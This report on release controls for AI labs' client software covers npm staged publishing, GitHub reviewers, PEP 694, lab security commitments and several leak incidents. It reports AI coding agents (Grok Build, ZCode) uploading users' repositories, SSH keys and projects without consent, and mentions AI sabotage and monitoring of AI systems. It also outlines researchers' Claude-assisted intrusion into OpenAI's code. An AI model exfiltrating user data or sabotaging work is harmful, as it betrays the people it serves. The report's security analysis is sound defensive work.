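A lab can keep the convenience of batch approval by limiting each batch to one release and requiring a passing report for every hash in it. If nine packages are built from the same source, the reviewer can examine the shared code once and then check the differences between platforms.

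A batch can also succeed only in part, because npm handles each version separately and does not withdraw the successful ones if another fails. If example-agent had a main package and eight platform packages, the lab should approve the platform packages first. Otherwise users could install a main package that refers to a program npm has not yet published.

NuGet has a similar feature for groups of packages. In *Introducing staged publishing on NuGet.org*, Douglas (2026) advises maintainers to compare the group with their release plan before they approve it. The plan is separate evidence of what the company meant to release, because someone wrote it before the build.

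### What npm's malware scan checks

Since July 2026 npm has also scanned new versions before users can install them. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*, npm then publishes the package, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. The scan typically takes about five minutes but can take 15 or more. For a staged version, npm disables the approval button until the scan finishes.

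GitHub describes the scan only as a search for malware, and its announcement doesn't suggest that npm looks for a publisher's own secrets. So example-agent 3.2.0 would probably pass despite Faults A, B and C. The scan is more likely to catch the attacker's line in Fault D, especially if that line resembles known malware.

That chance is hard to estimate. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* points out that GitHub has published neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. In April, when npm was already scanning every version, GitHub engineer Zachary Steindler wrote that people confirmed each detection before npm acted, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

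OpenSourceMalware argues that nobody could review so many detections within five minutes, so npm must now block some packages automatically, using quick checks that will miss carefully hidden malware. This is plausible but not certain, because npm can still hold suspicious packages for a person to review, and the five minutes may apply only to packages that raise no suspicion.

A lab can't use the scanning delay to correct a mistake after an ordinary publish, because `npm unpublish` doesn't work until the scan is over and the package is available. If the lab notices a source map one minute after publishing directly, it has to wait until the public can download the package before withdrawing it. With a staged release, the lab could reject the package.

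### Reviewers in the build service and plans for PyPI

A lab can also require approval before a package reaches the registry. In GitHub Actions, a workflow job can belong to an environment with required reviewers, and GitHub won't start the job until one of them approves it. Until then, the job also can't read the environment's secrets, including any publishing credential stored there.

Several default settings weaken this control, according to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*. A lab can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, but only one person has to approve. Administrators can bypass the rule unless the lab forbids it. Reviewers can also approve releases they started themselves unless the lab turns on a setting that prevents self-review. GitHub added this setting in October 2023 (*Actions*, 2023).

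Even with that setting on, GitHub compares the approver only with the person who started the workflow. A developer who wrote a change could still approve its release if a colleague started the workflow. The lab should also require a second person to review each change before it enters the release branch.

On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers work only for public repositories, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*. A closed-source lab therefore needs the Enterprise plan to use them.

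The reviewer approves a job before it runs, so if one job both builds and publishes the package, the package doesn't exist yet when the reviewer approves its release. If the lab splits the release into build, check and publish jobs, the approval should come just before the publish job.

PyPI has no holding area yet. *PEP 694* (Warsaw, Stufft and Durbin, 2022) proposes one but is still a draft after more than four years. A publisher would open a session, upload all the files for a release, test them through a private link and then publish them together. This would let a reviewer inspect both the wheels and the source distribution, which have different contents, before either became public.

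As drafted, the proposal would not create an independent approval step. It doesn't require a person or 2FA for the final step, and its sample workflow publishes automatically once the tests pass. Anyone with permission to upload to the project could replace a file in an open session or publish a session that someone else had started. The draft allows this because the damage is limited to files that are not yet public. But someone could replace a wheel after a reviewer approved it and before it reached PyPI, so the approval would have to include the hash of each file.

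Anyone who has the private link can download the waiting files without logging in, even someone who has since lost permission to upload. If a workflow prints the link in a log that outsiders can read, they can download the unreleased package too.

In *PEP 694 -- PyPI upload API 2.0 (Round 3)*, a discussion from 2026, the proposal's editor was still considering whether to move staging into a separate proposal. Participants also found that someone could upload a conflicting file through PyPI's older system while a session was being published. The editor planned to fix this, but the older system will remain, and it makes files public without staging them.

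| System | What someone approves | Does it require a person? | Does it require a different person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm staged publishing | An uploaded package | Yes, for staged versions | No |
| GitHub required reviewers | A job in a workflow | Yes, unless an administrator bypasses it | Only if the lab turns this on |
| PEP 694, as drafted | A group of files that can still change | No | No |

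### Automation and the power to stop a release

Douglas argues for an approval step because a successful build shows that the pipeline finished, but "It does not tell you that you meant to release." No test can establish that intention unless somebody has written it down. The unannounced module in Fault C worked perfectly, and only a person who knew the launch plan could say that it was too early to release it. Adding an approval step seems to contradict Boris Cherny's view, after the Claude Code leak, that a manual step had failed and needed more automation.

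InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* reports a similar argument among developers about npm's staged publishing. Security researcher Adnan Khan urged everyone who publishes on npm to turn it on immediately. One commenter called it a "band aid" that would hurt security in the long run, while another replied that it closed off a whole class of attacks on build services. A third pointed out that it helps only if maintainers use it.

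Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate manual work from manual decisions. When someone missed the manual step before the Claude Code leak, the release went ahead anyway. But if everyone forgets to approve a release, it isn't published. One package that Best left in npm's holding area was still waiting there a month later. A lab can therefore automate the building, packing and checking, as Cherny wants, and still leave the final decision to a person.

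Waiting for approval delays the release, which is a problem especially when it fixes a security hole. Staging can shorten the delay. Douglas suggests uploading a security fix before its planned announcement, so that the registry has finished its checks by then and a maintainer only has to approve it. That doesn't help with a flaw that attackers are already using. For those cases the lab needs approvers on call around the clock, or it will be tempted to let one person publish without a second person's approval.

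The harder problem is that an approver could easily start approving releases out of habit, without looking, because at Anthropic's pace they would see hundreds a year, nearly all of them harmless. That approver would add nothing, like the reviewer in the earlier calculation who always copies.

### Saving human review for unusual releases

A lab can protect its reviewers' attention by sending them only releases with unusual changes. The simplest rule approves a release automatically if its manifest is the same as last time and otherwise sends it to a reviewer. This would catch a new source map, but it would also approve releases with Faults B, C and D, which the manifest check misses, so the rule has to use the other checks as well.

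| What the checks find | What happens next | Example in 3.2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No new files or modules, no alerts, and a matching second build | Automatic approval | None |
| A new file, or a size outside its range | A reviewer decides whether the file should ship | Fault A |
| A working credential | The release stops, and the lab revokes the credential | Fault B |
| A module that nobody has cleared | Someone with the launch plan decides | Fault C |
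| A second build with a different hash | The release stops, and the security team investigates | Fault D |

A routine correction would go out without delay. The reviewer of an unusual release would get a specific question, such as "Should `src/kestrel/agent.ts` be public today?", which is much easier to answer well than "Is version 3.2.0 all right?"

As with the manifest, a second person should approve any change to these rules or to the list of cleared modules.

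Automatic approval does not fit well with npm's holding area, because npm requires a person with 2FA to approve every staged version. The lab could instead make the decision in its build service. GitHub is testing custom rules that let an outside program approve a job, and the program could approve routine releases and hold the others for a reviewer. But the workflow would then need permission to publish directly, and an attacker who took control of the workflow might be able to bypass the rule.

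Most labs would probably do better to keep npm's approval and make it quick. For a routine release, the approver would receive a short report that all the checks had passed, compare one hash and complete the 2FA challenge. That might take a minute a day, and the build service still couldn't publish on its own. A lab that releases dozens of times a day may find even this too slow and choose the automatic route.

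The lab should send some routine releases, chosen at random, for a full review. With one release a day, reviewing one in ten would mean about three a month. These reviews can find faults that all the automatic checks miss, and they make it riskier for an attacker to rely on keeping a change small enough to look routine. The lab can also include trial releases with planted faults to test whether its reviewers are still paying attention.

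## Release controls as one part of an AI lab's security

Some AI labs promise to split sensitive tasks between two people, but they mostly apply this to model weights. Their public commitments barely cover the client software that customers install. Package checks can't stop leaks through other routes, such as the company's website or an employee's own repository.

### What the labs have promised

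In an older post, *Frontier model security*, Anthropic called for "two-party control" over every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Under this arrangement, nobody has permanent access to critical systems, and an employee who needs to use one asks a colleague for temporary access.

In a May 2025 report, Anthropic described its ASL-3 protections, which are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The security measures include two-party authorization, a formal process for making changes, control over the software on employees' computers, and limits on how fast data can leave the network. Anthropic says all of them are meant to protect model weights.

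A limit on outgoing data helps protect model weights because the files are so large. If a limit were low enough that a thief would need 30 days to copy out 1 TB of weights, copying the 59.8 MB source map from the Claude Code leak would still take only about two and a half minutes. The limit would probably not apply to a package release, since the lab intends to send that file out.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, deals only with catastrophic risks. Its security recommendations mainly concern weight theft, and it recommends code review to limit AI models' opportunities for sabotage. Once AI can automate top-level research, the policy recommends that labs restrict even their chief executives and most privileged engineers. Anthropic offers these as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to follow them unilaterally.

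Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated in October 2026, sets out the company's plans. By January 2027, Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. By July 2027, it aims to have made most of the security improvements on a list meant to protect its weights and training from attackers. Client releases don't appear in the public goals, but Anthropic has redacted parts of the roadmap, so they might appear in the full version.

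Outsiders have little way to check. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the roadmap and the accompanying risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic also plans to have a third party review, about once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedures. None of those procedures concerns packages, so the reviewer would have no reason to look at how Anthropic releases Claude Code.

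OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes similar commitments and lists multi-party approval among the access controls for unreleased weights. To guard against insiders, OpenAI screens and trains its staff and monitors its systems for unusual activity. The framework does not mention client software or package releases, partly because it covers only severe harm, such as an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which a leaked client is very unlikely to cause.

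OpenAI also has a general security programme certified under ISO 27001, an international standard that lists controls for access to source code and the prevention of data leaks. So it may well have unpublished release rules.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards for the company's models, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. A package release could separate recommendation, approval and oversight in the same way, on a much smaller scale and without a board committee.

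The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also focuses on weights. It recommends stronger security for more capable models, using a scale that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, devised for protecting weights.

The labs are right to make protecting weights their first priority. Someone who stole them could run the model without any of the lab's safeguards, while a leaked client would mostly cause the lab financial loss and embarrassment. But a lab that already has a two-party system for its weights could extend it to npm releases with fairly little effort.

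### What official guidance asks for

The Secure Software Development Framework is general advice for software companies from NIST, the US standards agency. Version 1.1 dates from 2022, and NIST published a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025. Three of the framework's practices, PS.1 to PS.3, are about protecting software.

| Practice | What NIST recommends | What it would do for example-agent 3.2.0 |
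|---|---|---|
| PS.1 | Protect all forms of code from unauthorised access and tampering | Make the break-in behind Fault D harder |
| PS.2 | Give customers a way to verify a release | Let users detect a copy that someone altered after the release |
| PS.3 | Archive and protect each release, with records of where its components came from | Help the lab find out later which versions had a fault |

Of the three practices, PS.1 comes closest to covering accidental disclosure. NIST explains that restricting access to private code helps to prevent its theft, and publishing a source map gives unauthorised people access. But NIST's examples for PS.1 are mostly about restricting repositories, reviewing changes and signing code. A company could do all of that and still ship the map, because none of the three practices specifically includes comparing the finished package with a list of what may be public.

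In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI. It extends PS.1 to model weights and training data, and it recommends hashes or signatures for models as well as ordinary software. These additions help protect the model, but they don't add a check on what a client package discloses.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security measures, which apply to the most capable models, cover unreleased weights, the interfaces that give access to those weights, insider threats, and tests of whether the security works. OpenAI's framework has nearly the same headings and also serves as the company's public summary under the code. A lab could follow these measures without inspecting its client packages before release.

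### Leaks that bypass the package

A few days before the Claude Code leak, Anthropic left nearly 3,000 files open to the public through its content management system, the software it uses to prepare and publish web pages. One was a draft blog post about an unreleased model, known internally as Mythos and Capybara, that the company thought posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The leaked Claude Code source then gave further evidence of a model called Capybara, Nolan reports, so information about the model got out twice in about a week, by different routes.

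The best control here is a content system that keeps every new file private until someone decides to publish it. The lab can test this automatically by trying to open its unpublished files from an outside computer without logging in. It could also search its public web files for the same codenames it looks for in packages.

In June 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron got into OpenAI's internal code on GitHub. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, describes how they did it:

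1. OpenAI's public forum ran on Discourse, an open-source program that used an image library with a known bug. The library's developers had fixed the bug about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the fix.
2. With help from Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers made a malicious image that exploited the bug. It worked on their own copy of Discourse but not on OpenAI's forum, which stored program data at random places in memory.
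3. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and the new model quickly found a way around that defence.
4. The forum used the same login system as OpenAI's internal tools. A configuration fault in that system let the researchers take over an employee's account and reach the internal code.

Unnamed sources told *The Wall Street Journal* that the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", which would make it far more valuable than a client's source code. The researchers reported the flaws and stopped. OpenAI fixed the problem in about 14 hours and later paid a $6,500 bounty, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026).

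OpenAI could have kept the forum's login separate from its internal tools and given each employee access only to the repositories they needed. Package checks would not have stopped the researchers, because they read the code where OpenAI stored it.

Requiring a second person's approval would also have helped only in part. The researchers proved their access with a harmless pull request, which is a proposal to change the code. If a colleague has to approve every pull request, an attacker with one stolen account can't easily add malicious code. But employees don't need approval to read the code, so the attacker can still copy it.

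Employees can also leak credentials through their own public repositories. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that an xAI employee had exposed a key to several unreleased and private models, some of which seemed to have had extra training on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for secrets, warned the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

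A lab can search public repositories for its own key formats and send any match to the security team as well as to the employee. It can also issue keys that expire. A key that expired after a week would have stopped working long before the end of April.

In November 2026 the security company Claroc reported a leak through a tool that publishes apps. SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, then SpaceXAI), the company behind Grok, lets users describe an app to its Grok Build tool and publish the result at a web address. The addresses contain random-looking words, but browsers look them up through the Domain Name System (DNS), and those lookups can leave searchable records. Claroc used these records to find 43,601 addresses. According to *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026), Claroc tried nearly all of them, found 37,571 apps still online, and could open 94.7% of those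 without signing in.

Most of the open apps were harmless, such as games and calculators, but Claroc rated the material in about 2% as highly or critically sensitive. One timesheet app sent 18 passwords in plain text to every visitor's browser, much like the token in Fault B. Employees of SpaceXSI and its sister company X made 24 of the open apps, which exposed a confidential onboarding plan and a sales map covering 594 client accounts. The apps also exposed internal system addresses and proposals for US federal agencies, according to 凤凰网's *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026), a Chinese news report.

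Dent (2026), in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, blamed the leak on a flaw in Grok Build. SpaceXSI replied that apps stay private until their creators publish them and that its employees' accounts default to "Only you". But in the paid account that Claroc tested, the default was "Anyone with the link". If SpaceXSI is right about its employees' accounts, either the employees changed the setting on those 24 apps or the company introduced the "Only you" default after they published them.

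Making apps private by default would help, and a company could also require approval before an employee's app opens to outsiders. A login page alone is not enough. Claroc built a test app with Google sign-in for an imaginary sales team of four and found that an uninvited account could still read, edit and delete the customer records. The app checked each visitor's identity but not whether they belonged to the team.

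A coding agent can itself leak source code. In July 2026 a researcher found that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's command-line coding assistant, was sending users' entire repositories to the company's cloud storage (Axios, *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*, 2026). One user who ran it in their home folder saw it upload their SSH keys (which give access to other computers) and password database (Willison, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, 2026). The company promised to delete everything, but users still had reason to replace any exposed credentials.

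If an AI lab's engineers used a rival's agent that did this, the rival would receive the lab's source code. The control Anthropic lists over software on employees' computers would apply here, as would a block on connections to unapproved servers. Both protect source code as well as weights, provided the lab applies them to the computers its client developers use.

### Publishing the client's source on purpose

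A lab can also remove much of the harm of a source leak by publishing the client's source code. OpenAI did this with Codex CLI in April 2025, and Google with Gemini CLI in June 2025. Both used the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the required notices.

SpaceXSI and Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, published the source code of their client software only after users had lost trust in them. SpaceXSI released its command-line Grok Build under Apache 2.0 days after the discovery of the uploads. Z.ai made its coding tool ZCode open source on 21 September 2026, according to *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026). A developer who writes as ferstar had found that ZCode made encrypted copies of users' projects and tried to upload them without consent. One copy, containing 42,411 files from a commercial project, never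 left the developer's computer because all 564 upload attempts failed.

If example-agent were open source, the four faults in version 3.2.0 would matter to different degrees.

| Fault | Would it still do harm? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A: source map | Very little, if all the source is public | Anyone can already read the code |
| B: cloud token | Yes | The token works for whoever finds it |
| C: unannounced module | Yes, if the lab develops new features privately | The module reveals the lab's plans |
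| D: attacker's line | Yes, but outsiders could help to find it | They can rebuild the package from the public source and compare |

Because of fault C, a lab must choose how it develops the client. If it does all the work in public, outsiders can see features before launch. If it works in a private repository and copies finished code to a public one, it can keep new features secret, but a source map from the private build would expose them. The copying step is itself a release pipeline, so it needs a list of permitted files and a scan for secrets, as an npm package does.

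The lab also has to decide how much of the commit history to publish, since it can still contain deleted passwords and the names of unannounced products. Z.ai published ZCode with only two commits and left out the earlier history. This is safer for confidentiality, and most labs that open-source an existing client should probably do the same.

Publishing source code without its history limits what users can check, however. Ferstar confirmed that the upload code was gone from the published version, but nobody outside Z.ai can see when a developer added it or how it changed. Public source also shows only what the client sends, so users still have to trust the company about what happens to the data on its servers. Z.ai had two outside organisations check the storage it had used for the uploads. One found it empty, and the other reported that the storage area was gone.

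Publishing the source makes some of the earlier controls more useful, including npm's provenance attestations and independent rebuilding. A user worried about secret uploads can look for them in the code, although this helps only if the company built the package from the code it published.

The main drawback of open-sourcing a harness is commercial. Nolan points out that some of Claude Code's abilities come from its harness and not from the model. An open-source licence would let competitors use such a harness legally without rewriting it. Alibaba, for example, based its coding agent Qwen Code on Gemini CLI and adapted it to its own models.

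OpenAI and Google evidently found this drawback acceptable. Their clients bring in customers for their models, and a rival can't get the models by copying the client. The decision is harder for a company whose harness is clearly better than its competitors', because it would be giving away an advantage. It also couldn't withdraw code it had released under Apache 2.0, since the licence is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms. It could close later versions, but competitors could keep developing the last open one.
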